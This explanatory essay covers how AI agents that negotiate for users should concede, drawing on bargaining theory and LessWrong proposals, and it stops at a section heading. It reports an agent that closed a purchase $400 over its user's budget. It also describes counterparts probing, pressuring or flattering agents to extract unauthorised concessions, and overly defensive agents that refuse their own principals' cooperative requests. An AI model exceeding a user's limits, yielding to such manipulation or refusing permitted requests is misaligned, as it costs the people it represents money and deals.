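# Concession policies for AI agents that negotiate on behalf of users

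## Bargaining through an agent when both sides mean to be fair

Bargaining is how parties settle the terms of a deal that they all prefer to no deal, though each wants different terms. Landlords and tenants bargain over rent, and firms and suppliers over prices and delivery dates. People have long paid lawyers, brokers and estate agents to bargain for them, and some now use AI systems. Pine AI handles phone disputes such as bill negotiations for its customers, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists it among several products that already send an AI agent to deal with other people on a user's behalf. Walmart uses an automated platform to negotiate supplier contracts that are too numerous for human negotiators to handle individually, as Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues note in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been asking law firms how an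 agent can serve a client and still reach fair outcomes, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting.

A delegate agent is an AI system that negotiates for a person or firm, called its principal or user, and can make offers that bind them. The counterpart is the human or AI on the other side. Some counterparts simply want as much as they can get, but this section is about how far the agent should give way to those who sincerely hold a view of what is fair and still ask for more than the agent thinks right.

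### What there is to divide

Suppose a seller would accept $60 or more for a used bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to $100. Economists call these limits reservation values, the worst terms each party would accept rather than have no deal. The $40 difference between them is the surplus, the total gain from a sale. If talks fail, the seller keeps the bicycle, the buyer keeps her money, and neither gains anything. This outcome is the disagreement point.

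At a price of $80, each side gains $20. At $95, the seller gains $35 and the buyer $5. Every price from $60 to $100 lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which neither side can gain without the other losing. But if the two haggle for so long that the buyer spends $10 on bus fares, their combined gain falls from $40 to $30, and an earlier deal could have left both better off. The lost $10 is forgone surplus, value that neither side receives because a deal failed, shrank or came late.

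The frontier separates wasteful outcomes from the rest, but it doesn't determine a price or who should get what. Deciding that involves views of fairness.

Two freelancers, Ana and Ben, have finished a job together. The client will pay them a $100 bonus, but only if their delegate agents agree on how to divide it. Ana's agent holds that $50 each is fair. Ben's agent holds that Ben should get $60 because he worked 60% of the hours. These are the two sides' fair points, the divisions that each sincerely regards as right. Ana's $50 and Ben's $60 add up to $10 more than the bonus, and if the agents do not settle that difference, both freelancers get nothing.

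### Rival rules of fair division

Theory does not settle which agent is right, though economists have worked on the question since 1950. In *The Bargaining Problem*, published that year, Nash described a negotiation by the set of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing and the payoffs they get if they don't, called the disagreement point. His rule picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. For Ana and Ben, the product is 50 × 50 = 2,500 at an equal split and 40 × 60 = 2,400 at Ben's preferred one, so the Nash solution is $50 each, assuming a dollar is worth the same to both of them at every amount.

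The argument for the product is that it meets four conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable rule might be expected to meet. Kıbrıs (2008) explains them in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The rule should waste nothing, treat the parties alike when their positions are alike, and not depend on the units in which anyone measures their own satisfaction. And if some possible agreements disappear but the one the parties would have chosen is still available, they should still choose it. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets all four.

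The last condition is the controversial one. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces it with the requirement that a party should not end up worse off when the set of possible agreements grows and the other side's best possible outcome stays the same. The Nash rule can violate this requirement. The rule that meets it, along with Nash's first three conditions, gives the parties gains in proportion to the most that each could have gained.

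In the basic version of Ana and Ben's problem, the two rules agree because each freelancer could get at most the full $100. If the client's contract forbids paying Ben more than $60 of the bonus, the rules give different answers. Nash's conditions still lead to a 50/50 split, because the positions are symmetrical without the clause and the clause still allows that split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the $100 in proportion to each freelancer's best possible gain, which is $100 for Ana and now $60 for Ben. Ana therefore gets $62.50 and Ben gets $37.50, each 62.5% of their best possible gain.

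| Rule | Ana / Ben, no cap | Ana / Ben, Ben capped at $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 |
| Split by hours worked | $40 / $60 | $40 / $60 |
| Nash (largest product of gains) | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (gains in proportion to best possible gain) | $50 / $50 | $62.50 / $37.50 |

Ben may well find it absurd to lose $12.50 because of a ceiling he was never going to exceed. Ana's agent could still defend the result in good faith, since a theorem supports it. If it did, and Ben's agent kept asking for $60, their claims would be $22.50 apart instead of $10.

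Neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky calculation takes account of the hours Ben worked. Kıbrıs points out that Nash's framework treats two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point as the same problem, however else they differ, and that critics have objected to this. A weighted version of the Nash rule can reproduce Ben's claim. If Ana's gain is raised to the power 0.4 and Ben's to the power 0.6, the product of the two is largest at a 40/60 split. But in the theory those exponents represent bargaining power, and none of the axioms bases them on hours worked. The formal work therefore doesn't refute Ben's agent, because it leaves out the consideration the agent relies on.

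Negotiators have more to disagree about when the terms of a deal also change its total value. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives a small case in which two players must pick the same option or get nothing. One option gives them 4 and 1, the other 2 and 2. Someone who cares about the total picks the first, and someone who cares about the worse-off player picks the second. Under the Nash rule, they would toss a coin between the two. All three principles are impartial, in that swapping the players' names would not change the result.

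### Sincere claims, bluffs and mistakes

Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when designers separately train agents on inconsistent principles of this kind. This is the same as honest disagreement between negotiators, where each side sincerely considers a different point fair and neither is bluffing. Ana's and Ben's agents are in that position by construction. In practice, an agent that receives a demand for $60 also has to consider two other explanations.

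One possibility is that the demand is strategic. Ben's agent may think $50 is fair but ask for $60 because it loses nothing by asking. Agreeing on a rule does not remove this temptation, because applying the rule still requires facts that only the parties know. Kıbrıs gives the example of a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it, with the Nash rule setting the rate. The candidate country wants a high tariff. If it is averse to risk and admits it, the rule sets the tariff at a third of the maximum. If it pretends to be indifferent to risk, the tariff is half the maximum. Pretending benefits the candidate whatever the Union does, and the Union, which wants a low tariff, has the same incentive. Two agents could therefore sincerely commit to the Nash rule and each still have a reason to misdescribe its principal.

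The other explanation is an error of fact. Ben's agent may believe that he worked 60% of the hours when the timesheets show 52%. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models this kind of failure between a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that follow the same fairness rule but have different information about how much the buyer values the goods. In the bicycle sale, suppose both agents aim to split the surplus equally. The seller's agent estimates that the buyer values the bicycle at $100 and holds out for $80. The buyer's agent puts the value at $75 and will not go above $67.50, so they fail to trade.

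The three cases call for different responses. Evidence can settle a mistake if it addresses the point in dispute; in Xie's model, verification recovers trade only when it does. A timesheet would settle how many hours Ben worked, but it would not persuade Ana's agent that hours ought to count. A bluff calls for firmness, since giving way to it makes the next bluff worthwhile. In an honest disagreement, there may be nothing to verify and nobody to deter, in which case the agent need only try to save the deal.

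A sincere agent, a misinformed agent and a bluffing agent could all write "Ben should get $60 because he did 60% of the work." The bluffing agent would choose those words after looking for the most respectable principle that supports a high number. Each agent loses nothing by sending the sentence, so Ana's agent learns little from it about which kind of agent it is dealing with.

Some claims of fairness are easy to reject. Stastny and colleagues compare an agreement that pays two players 15 and 10 with one that pays them 1 and 11. No impartial principle would justify choosing the second, because it has a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum payoff. A player who insists on it is therefore not following an impartial idea of fairness. But this test catches only extreme demands, and a competent bluffer will make demands that some principle can justify.

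AI agents have already made the opposite mistake and treated sincere behaviour as cheating. Stastny and colleagues trained agents that cooperate by maximising a chosen measure of joint welfare and punish the other player when they detect a defection. In one test game, two players collect coins on a grid. The coins that both players must pick up together produce the highest total reward but benefit one player more than the other. A player that cares about equality will therefore sometimes take a coin reserved for itself to even things out. The welfare-maximising agents classified some such moves as defection and punished them, although the other player was pursuing an impartial goal. Across the bargaining games, pairs of agents trained on different welfare measures did far worse than pairs trained on the same one. These agents had full knowledge of each other's rewards, which no agent in a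 commercial negotiation can expect. An agent that has only messages to judge by should be more likely to mistake fairness for cheating.

### Concession policies and how they fail

An agent has to decide what to offer next even when it cannot tell which kind of counterpart it faces. A concession policy is the rule that determines what an agent offers and accepts at each point, given the time left and what the counterpart has done. Two examples are "ask for $50 until the last round, then accept anything above $40" and "concede a dollar whenever the other side does". The policy may be written explicitly in code, or it may be implicit in a language model's behavior without anyone having designed it.

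A concession policy can fail by giving too much. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $100, and Ana's agent, which considers an even split fair, always settles halfway between that split and whatever Ben's agent claims. If Ben's agent sincerely claims $60, Ben gets $55 and Ana gets $45, which seems a decent compromise. But if it claims $80, Ben gets $65, and if it claims the whole $100, he gets $75. A counterpart can therefore exploit the policy by claiming more than it believes is fair.

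Rigidity can also lose deals that both sides wanted. If Ana's agent will take nothing under $50 and Ben's nothing under $60, both freelancers get nothing. Ana's rigidity is hard to justify if only this negotiation counts. Suppose Ben's agent makes a final offer of $40. Holding out for $50 wins Ana $10 if Ben's agent gives in and costs her $40 if it does not, so it pays only if the chance of its giving in is better than four in five. The argument for holding out depends on later negotiations and on what counterparts learn from this one. One answer from theory is to accept an unfair division only in a way that leaves the side that claimed too much worse off than if it had claimed a fair share.

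Both failures have turned up in practice. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study of AI buyers and sellers in which one user hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that typically costs $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount but closed at $900, which was $400 over the user's budget. In the same study, buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than they did when the agents were evenly matched, and sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. The iPhone purchase is an extreme case because the agent exceeded its user's limit rather than merely conceding too readily within it.

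An agent that bargains harder to avoid conceding too much tends to increase the risk of reaching no deal. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) proposes a model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness makes talks more likely to break down. In this model, two similar players end up with an equal split. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar tension among language models in a competition where 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then played about 180,000 negotiations. Agents whose instructions stressed dominance claimed more value in the deals they closed but reached impasse more often, while those whose instructions stressed warmth closed more deals but earned less in each. These correlations are in the expected direction, but the entrants chose their own instructions, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways too.

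### What delegation adds

Everything so far would also apply if Ana and Ben were bargaining in person. Sending an agent changes two things. The first is how much the negotiator knows about the person it serves. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons an agent can get its user's preferences wrong. People cannot fully state what they want, and agents misread what people do state. They expect agents to misread people less as models improve, but say the gaps in what people state may persist.

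Ana, for example, has probably not told her agent whether she would rather take $40 than lose the bonus. She may not have mentioned that she hopes to work with Ben again next month, which would affect how hard the agent should push him. She may never have considered whether hours should count. The agent needs some answer on each point before it can concede sensibly, and it infers any that the brief leaves out. The $50 it defends as Ana's fair point may then be little more than the model's own default.

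Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives an idea of how much an agent can misjudge its user's preferences. Employees in six offices each had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they like to read, and an agent then traded books for them. Participants also ranked ten books themselves. The agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get about half. That may be surprisingly good for so short a conversation, as Anthropic says, but the agent was still wrong on nearly two pairs in five. The market fell short of its potential mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, and much less because of how they traded.

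A longer briefing helps with this up to a point. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier marketplace, used an intake interview to collect each person's asking prices and preferred negotiating style. The agent can also go back to the user with questions, though a user who must approve every concession has not delegated much. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should consult its user, and the company has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the task and the rules the agent must follow.

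The second change is that one model bargains for many people at once. A human negotiator with a weakness for round numbers loses money only for her few clients. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) observes that when firms let language models negotiate contracts, the models' concessions directly determine the terms, and systematic errors scale across transactions just as the gains do. Instructions from individual users may not vary the models' behaviour enough to prevent this. When Anthropic re-ran its book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites some evidence to the contrary, from experiments by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes still varied substantially depending on who had delegated the negotiation.

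Outsiders can study an agent's concession habits to the extent that those habits belong to the model. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* says that the person on the other end of the conversation may "probe, pressure, flatter, or manufacture urgency" to get concessions that the user never authorised. A firm that deals with thousands of customers' agents can try a different approach on each and keep whatever works. If it finds that a certain model gives up $5 after the third refusal, it can refuse three times in every later conversation with that model. The user whose agent made the original concession may have benefited, because the deal would otherwise have failed, but other users of the same model get worse deals because of what the firm learned.

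Making the agent suspicious of everyone is a poor defence. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* warns of agents so defensive that they refuse even their own principals' cooperative requests. Such an agent would treat Ben's sincere claim as an attack. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic wants its agents to keep a necessary scepticism towards AI counterparts without becoming excessively suspicious.

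## Theory: conceding without rewarding inflated claims

If Ana's agent always moves halfway to Ben's claim, each extra dollar he claims gets him 50 cents more. Moving a quarter of the way instead would only reduce that to 25 cents. As long as Ben's share rises with his claim, he does better by claiming more, whatever he believes about fairness.

Ana's agent can respond by inflating its own claim. If both agents ask for the whole $100 and meet in the middle, each freelancer gets $50. They would get $50 each even if Ben had worked 90% of the hours, because the claims no longer contain any information about what either side thinks is fair.

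Refusing every demand above $50 removes the temptation to inflate demands, but it loses the whole bonus whenever Ben's agent sincerely holds out for $60. Work that began on LessWrong, a discussion forum for decision theory and AI, looks for a policy between these two.

### Unfair deals in which both sides lose

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two programs that can read each other's source code play four rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The final scores are (12, 12) if both cooperate in every round and (8, 8) if both defect in every round.

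Suppose the second program offers to cooperate in three rounds if the first cooperates in all four. The result would be (9, 14). The first program would gain a point over mutual defection, but Yudkowsky thinks it should obviously refuse. Otherwise, any opponent that could read its code would offer this bargain instead of (12, 12).

Now suppose the second program sincerely regards (11, 13) as fair, while the first regards (12, 12) as fair. If the first program agrees to (11, 13), it gives others a reason to skew their ideas of fairness. It can safely agree to (10, 11), though, because the second program then gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have had at (12, 12), so nobody would adopt a skewed idea of fairness to get that result. The second program can agree for the same reason, since the first gets 10 instead of the 11 it would have had at (11, 13). Both programs do better than they would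 at (8, 8).

Yudkowsky's rule lets an agent accept less than its fair point gives it, but only in deals that also give the counterpart less than that point would. The agent lists acceptable outcomes, starting with the fair one and getting worse for both sides at every step. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), so the agent loses two points per step and the counterpart loses one. The counterpart makes a similar list from its own fair point, and the two settle where the lists meet. If the terms become too lopsided before that, the agent can stop and let the deal fail.

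Ana's and Ben's agents could do this if they had a way to give up part of the bonus, for instance by returning it to the client. With Ana's share written first, her agent's offers would go from $50/$50 to $48/$49, then $46/$48 and so on. Ben's agent's offers would go from $40/$60 to $39/$58, then $38/$56. After ten steps each, both agents would reach $30/$40. If Ben's agent had started by claiming $70 for him, the offers would have met at $10/$30. Ben therefore gets $50 if his agent claims $50, $40 if it claims $60, and $30 if it claims $70.

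Exaggeration is no longer profitable, but a $10 disagreement has cost the pair $30. The steps in this example are steeper than necessary, because the argument holds as long as Ben loses something each time. If he loses less per step, the lists meet sooner.

### Refusing some of the time

Many deals offer no convenient way to throw away part of their value, but any deal can fail, so one reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested randomizing between agreement and failure. The first program could accept (11, 13) with a probability of 80% and otherwise fall back on (8, 8), instead of looking for an outcome like (10, 11). Its opponent would then get 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points on average, the same as it would get at the first program's fair point. The first program would average 10.4.

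The same reasoning gives Ana's agent a formula for how often to accept. Suppose Ben's agent makes a final demand of *d* dollars for Ben, and both freelancers get nothing if Ana's agent refuses. If Ana's agent accepts with probability *p*, Ben expects *p* × *d*. He could have had $50 for certain by asking for $50, so exaggerating earns him less on average only if *p* × *d* is below 50, which means *p* must be below 50/*d*. Ana expects *p* × (100 − *d*), which grows with *p*, so her agent should accept as often as it can within that limit.

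When Ben demands $60, the limit is 83.3%. If Ana's agent accepts 82% of the time, Ben's expected share is $49.20 and Ana's is $32.80. The table compares this with simpler policies. Each cell gives Ana's expected share and then Ben's. The last column uses acceptance probabilities of 82%, 69% and 59% for the three demands above $50.

| Ben's demand | Meet halfway | Always accept | Refuse above $50 | Accept with probability just under 50/*d* |
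|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 | $50 / $50 |
| $60 | $45 / $55 | $40 / $60 | $0 / $0 | $32.80 / $49.20 |
| $70 | $40 / $60 | $30 / $70 | $0 / $0 | $20.70 / $48.30 |
| $80 | $35 / $65 | $20 / $80 | $0 / $0 | $11.80 / $47.20 |

Once Ben's side makes a final demand of $60, Ana does best by accepting it, since a certain $40 is better than an 82% chance of $40. But an agent known to accept everything will soon face demands of $80 or $99. The randomising agent gives Ben's side no reason to demand more than $50, and if his side sincerely demands $60 anyway, the two sides still usually reach a deal.

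Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, takes this version from a later novel by Yudkowsky, in which children learn to divide twelve sweets. A child offered five accepts with a probability slightly under 6/7. The novel stresses that the refusals are not retaliation, because the other child may have made an honest mistake. Samin points out that the 2013 suggestion lacked the "slightly under". At exactly 80%, the opponent does equally well by demanding 13 or agreeing to 12, so it has no reason to prefer the fair deal.

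Other acceptance curves would also deter inflated claims. A commenter on Samin's post proposed accepting any fraction of the money with a probability equal to that fraction, so Ana's agent would accept $40 only 40% of the time. Ben would still do best by asking for an equal split. But if he demanded $60, Ana would receive $16 on average and Ben $24. The 50/*d* curve is the most lenient one that still deters inflated claims, so it suits cases where the claimant may well be sincere. People in experiments behave somewhat similarly. According to the reference page *Ultimatum Game*, they almost always accept an equal split, and are more likely to reject an offer the lower it is.

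How far below the limit Ana's agent should stay depends on which other agents Ben's agent might be facing. Yudkowsky raised this in the discussion of the 2013 post, where he imagined a population in which a few agents accept exploitative terms. Suppose Ben's agent can't tell whether it has met an agent that accepts $60 demands 82% of the time or one that always accepts them. If more than about 7% of agents always accept, demanding $60 earns Ben over $50 on average. If 20% always accept, the others have to accept less than 79% of the time to bring Ben's average back below $50. Ana's expected share then falls only from $32.80 to about $31.60.

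### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

Stuart Armstrong replied to Yudkowsky's post with a scheme that wastes less. Each player names the division it considers fair, and each receives what the other player's division gives it. Ben's agent thinks Ana deserves $40 and Ana's agent thinks Ben deserves $50, so they get those amounts and forgo the remaining $10. They would forgo $30 under the descending lists, and an average of $18 when Ana's agent refuses 18% of the time.

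Ben can't gain by exaggerating, because his agent's claim determines only Ana's share. Armstrong argued that no scheme could do better for both players if neither may receive more than the other considers fair. The descending lists support this argument. If each dollar an agent gives up costs the other side 10 cents instead of 50, the lists meet at $38.89 for Ana and $48.89 for Ben. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the meeting point approaches $40 and $50.

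The agents could agree on a lottery instead of returning money to the client. The lottery would have a 50% chance of Ben's preferred split, a 40% chance of Ana's, and a 10% chance of no deal. On average, Ana would get $40 and Ben $50.

But a player who loses nothing by making an excessive claim has no reason to hold back. Ben's agent could claim the entire $100, and Ben would still get his $50 while Ana got nothing. One commenter used the term "pirates" for agents that put their own payoff first and, when two options pay them the same, choose whichever is worse for the other player. Pirates are an artificial case, but an agent that has a slight grudge or makes errors could do the same damage. Even a tiny penalty for claiming too much would stop a pirate. Another commenter worried about blackmail, since Ben's agent would lose nothing by threatening to lower its idea of Ana's fair share. Armstrong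 replied that players can make such threats under any system, including one that picks a dictator at random.

Yudkowsky objected that if agents lose nothing by making inflated claims against most of the population, a single agent that gives in is enough to make such claims worthwhile for everyone. Two agents that both inflate their claims also waste a lot. If Ana's and Ben's agents each demand $80, each freelancer gets $20 and together they forgo $60. A delegate agent that can't be sure what kinds of counterparts it will face therefore has reason to penalize inflated claims, though a penalty of a few percent may be enough.

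Scott Garrabrant generalized the idea to any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of all outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The players keep only the outcomes that are in everyone's fair set. They then choose one for which no other remaining outcome would make a player better off without making another worse off.

For this to work, the fair sets must have some outcome in common. Garrabrant guarantees such an outcome by placing a condition on each player. Whatever the others do, the player must have at least one response that it regards as leaving it unexploited, and these responses must change without sudden jumps as the others' behaviour changes. (Formally, the acceptable responses form a non-empty convex set that varies with a closed graph.) Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then shows that the fair sets always share an outcome, even when the players are separately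 designed agents with quite different views of fairness.

One of Garrabrant's examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each also insists that for every unit by which it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall at least a tenth of a unit short of 0.8. They cooperate with probability 23/30, and each gets about 0.77. Armstrong's scheme would have given each player 0.8, so the penalty that deters pirates lowers each player's payoff here by only about 0.03.

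The theorem doesn't guarantee that the overlap contains a good deal. A player that feels safe only when it defects meets Garrabrant's condition, and two such players will agree on mutual defection. The overlap can also contain several outcomes that are equally hard to improve on, and the procedure doesn't determine which to choose. For example, if one player always cooperates and considers that fair, the result depends on an arbitrary choice. Garrabrant's condition also suits players that can accurately predict each other's strategies, which Ana's and Ben's agents can't do from an exchange of messages.

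### When a refusal costs the claimant little

The 50/*d* formula assumes that Ben gets nothing if the talks fail. Suppose he could instead take another job worth $20. If Ana's agent still accepts a $60 demand 82% of the time, he can expect $52.80, which is more than $50, so exaggerating is profitable again. When a party gets *b* without a deal, the limit on the acceptance rate becomes (50 − *b*)/(*d* − *b*), which here is 75%. The $20 may also change what is fair. The Nash rule here gives both sides equal gains over what they'd have without a deal. Ben's share would now be $60, so an agent that follows the rule should drop its objection to his claim.

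Yudkowsky used the example of a paperclip buyer to warn about outside options. An agent might sell the buyer half as many paperclips as usual at an unfairly low price, thinking the smaller quantity penalizes the buyer enough. But if another seller does the same, the buyer gets the usual number for less money. This is a serious problem for agents negotiating with large firms, because a firm that one customer's agent turns away may have thousands of other customers.

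Rare refusals are enough, however, when failure hurts the counterpart badly. Samin applies the rule to chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. A crash costs each driver 100 points, a driver who holds course while the other swerves gets 5, and a fair arrangement is worth 2. If a driver swerves 97% of the time, an aggressive opponent can expect 1.85 points, slightly less than it would get by being fair.

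A bigger problem is that a refusal in ordinary bargaining seldom ends the talks. Suppose Ben's agent demands $90, which Ana's agent accepts with a probability of 51%, and then demands $50 if Ana's agent refuses. Ben's expected payoff is $70.40, which is more than the fair $50. His outside option is in effect the fair deal, so the limit on the acceptance probability drops to zero for every demand above $50. A policy that works for a single take-it-or-leave-it demand can therefore be badly exploitable over several rounds.

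One participant in the discussion of Samin's post suggested rejecting all the early demands with certainty, making counteroffers, and randomising only once, when the counterpart has reached its best offer. Ana's agent would have to establish that the offer is final and then refuse to reopen the talks. Another participant objected that people come back with better offers for good reasons. Their alternative may have turned out worse than they expected, or they may have learned something about what the goods are worth. An agent can't easily tell such a counterpart from one that was testing it. The agent could perhaps reopen the talks only for new evidence that it can check, such as Ben's timesheet.

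Ben's agent must also know about the policy and believe it will be followed. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee at a financial technology company who tried this before a performance review. The employee gave their boss a schedule, promising to stay for certain after the best possible rating, with 90% probability after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if placed on an improvement plan. The rating was average, so the employee rolled a ten-sided die, got a 6, and stayed.

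The boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to commit to a random seed in advance so that the boss could check the draw, but the boss considered this unnecessary. Software could do this easily. Ana's agent could send a coded version of its random number before Ben's agent makes a demand, and reveal the number afterwards. It's harder to prove that Ana won't phone Ben the next day and take the $40 herself. The employee's story is also a single case from a team that worked with risk every day, and we can't tell from it whether the schedule affected the rating. One commenter predicted that the tactic would permanently damage trust elsewhere.

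Sometimes the agent can't see exactly how much the other side is claiming. For example, a supplier may quote a reasonable price in a contract whose service terms are vague enough to let it cut corners later. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a responder that gets only a noisy signal of a claim before deciding whether to accept it. If the two sides meet repeatedly and both see the signal, the responder can deter aggressive claims by refusing whenever the signal exceeds a known limit, though the noise means it will sometimes refuse a modest claim too. If only the responder sees the signal, deterrence is impossible for a wide class of strategies. This suggests that Ana's agent should tell Ben's agent how it interprets an offer and what its limit is, even when it must guess part of what the offer contains.

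Using dollars also hides the fact that people's satisfaction has no common scale. The scores in (12, 12) don't show that the two players are equally well off, because either player's scale could be stretched or shifted without changing that player's choices. Yudkowsky accepts this and assumes that some method has already identified the fair outcome. The rule then compares what Ben gets with what he would have got from the fair outcome, so Ana's agent never has to weigh his satisfaction against hers.

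The policy does depend on how Ben feels about risk. If his satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, the limit at a $60 demand rises from 83% to 91%, and an agent that accepts 82% of the time is refusing more often than it has to. If he has a $60 bill to pay and $50 is almost useless to him, he will prefer an 82% chance of $60 to a certain $50, and the policy won't deter him from demanding $60. Ben's agent also has a reason to misrepresent his preferences, like the candidate country in Kıbrıs's tariff example. When the other side's payoffs are unknown, Samin advises not giving in at all, or giving in only with a probability low enough to be safe. That may be sensible against a threat, but in an honest disagreement it would prevent many good deals.

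### Counterparts that don't adjust

The penalties only deter claimants that take them into account. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why we should expect a counterpart to do so. Ana's agent fixes its policy regardless of what Ben's agent will do, because adjusting would make it exploitable. Ben's agent may reason the same way. If it believes that most agents give in to a firm demand, it may commit to demanding $60 without looking at Ana's policy.

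*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a case in which two AIs can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either discovers the conflict.

Samin recommends ignoring such commitments. Ana's agent should accept a $60 demand with the same probability whether Ben's agent has just thought of it or bound itself to it last week. Committing to the demand then earns Ben less than asking for $50 would have, so a counterpart that foresees this won't commit. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on that foresight. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer that had fixed its offer before it knew whom it would be playing. Refusing that offer can't change it and can only influence later ones.

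Firms could also commit by sending someone who has no power to negotiate. In the discussion of Samin's post, one participant compared this to customer service staff whose job is to send people away empty-handed and never pass a complaint upwards. An AI agent with fixed terms would serve the same purpose. Ana's agent should treat that agent's demand as the firm's own, since the firm chose to send it. But it shouldn't treat every fixed term as an inflated claim. Another participant pointed out that a lender that repossesses a house after missed payments is acting in its own interest, regardless of the effect on other borrowers, and that people who ignore warnings of repossession will fare badly.

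The fair point itself has to be moderate, and the formula can't ensure this. Suppose Ana's agent declares that $80 for Ana is fair and accepts any larger demand *d* from Ben with probability just under 20/*d*. If Ben's agent takes that policy as given and makes the demand that earns the most on average, it will ask for $20, leaving $80 for Ana. But if Ben's agent has adopted the same policy in reverse, even Armstrong's scheme gives them only $20 each. The theory gives an agent a reason to choose a moderate fair point if it expects to meet others that resist as firmly as it does, but not if it expects them to give in easily.

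DiGiovanni has a separate objection to the descending lists. Suppose Ben's agent is confident that Ana's will back down in an ordinary standoff. If Ben's agent agrees to use the lists, a clash will do less harm to both sides, so Ana's agent can risk demanding more. Ben's agent may therefore prefer the ordinary standoff. Ana's agent could promise to make the same opening demand either way, but Ben's agent will find it hard to verify what Ana's would have demanded without the lists.

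DiGiovanni's later *Taboo "equilibrium"* extends the point by arguing that an agent gives the other side a reason to demand more if it looks at that side's commitments before making its own, or lowers its demands whenever the two sides' demands conflict. Both essays are about powerful AI systems in high-stakes conflicts, possibly with no earlier dealings to learn from. A company that tests its demands on thousands of customers' agents can learn that asking for $60 brings in less than asking for $50, whatever it thinks is fair. The case for the randomised policy is therefore stronger against such a company than against Ben, who will have one such negotiation and believes in his claim. The research agenda's remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, is meant to make clashes less harmful to both sides without requiring them to agree on what is fair.

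### Who pays for deterrence

Ana wants her bonus, but if her agent refuses a sincere final demand of $60 from Ben's agent 18% of the time, she loses $7.20 on average and Ben loses $10.80. Because the demand is sincere, refusing it exposes no bluff. If she never deals with Ben or his agent again, any benefit from refusing goes to other people.

A participant in *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, objected that someone who turns down $2 from a person who can't predict their behaviour loses $2 without changing what anyone will offer in future. Another participant replied that the person making the offer needn't be a perfect predictor if the game is repeated. Either can be right, depending on whether anyone who hears about the refusal will later make a demand of the same agent.

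How a delegate agent responds to an inflated claim usually affects other negotiations, because one model negotiates for many users. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the strongest effect of giving in to extortion is to encourage others to try it. *A case for fairness-enforcing irrational behavior* adds that if an AI insists on fairness no matter what, nobody gains by building a tougher bargainer to use against it. Refusing unfair demands therefore benefits all the model's users, but any user who loses a deal as a result bears that loss alone.

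Randomising is worthwhile only if enough counterparts are opportunists. As a rough calculation, suppose a provider's agents face many $100 divisions like Ana's. Some counterparts are sincere and will always demand $60. The rest are opportunists, who will demand $90 from an agent that accepts everything but only $50 from one that randomises. Randomising earns $40 more for each user who meets an opportunist and $7.20 less for each user who meets a sincere claimant, so users gain on average if more than about 15% of counterparts are opportunists. If opportunists would demand no more than $60 even from an agent that accepts everything, the threshold rises to 42%.

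Those proportions have to be measured, and they will differ between a second-hand book marketplace and a telephone contract. A user who doesn't yet know which kind of counterpart she will meet could reasonably agree to the policy when opportunists are common. Once the $60 demand has arrived, she will want her agent to make an exception, and so will every other user in her position. The provider therefore has to ask for her consent before the negotiation starts and tell her that her agent will sometimes turn down money she would have taken. Counterparts also need to know about the policy, and outsiders can test whether a deployed agent follows it.

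Some users can't afford the risk. If Ana needs the $40 for rent, her agent should take it. If agents accept $60 demands 82% of the time for everyone else, the policy can still deter those demands as long as the exceptions cover fewer than about 7% of users and counterparts can't tell who those users are.

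## Theory: recovering the value lost to disagreement

A firm policy gives up value for deterrence even when there is nobody to deter. When Ben's claim is sincere, Yudkowsky's rule and its variants cost the two freelancers between $10 and $30 of their $100. Several proposals try to reduce this loss, and each requires the agents to share a list of principles, a procedure, or the ability to read each other's code.

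### Agents that can switch principles

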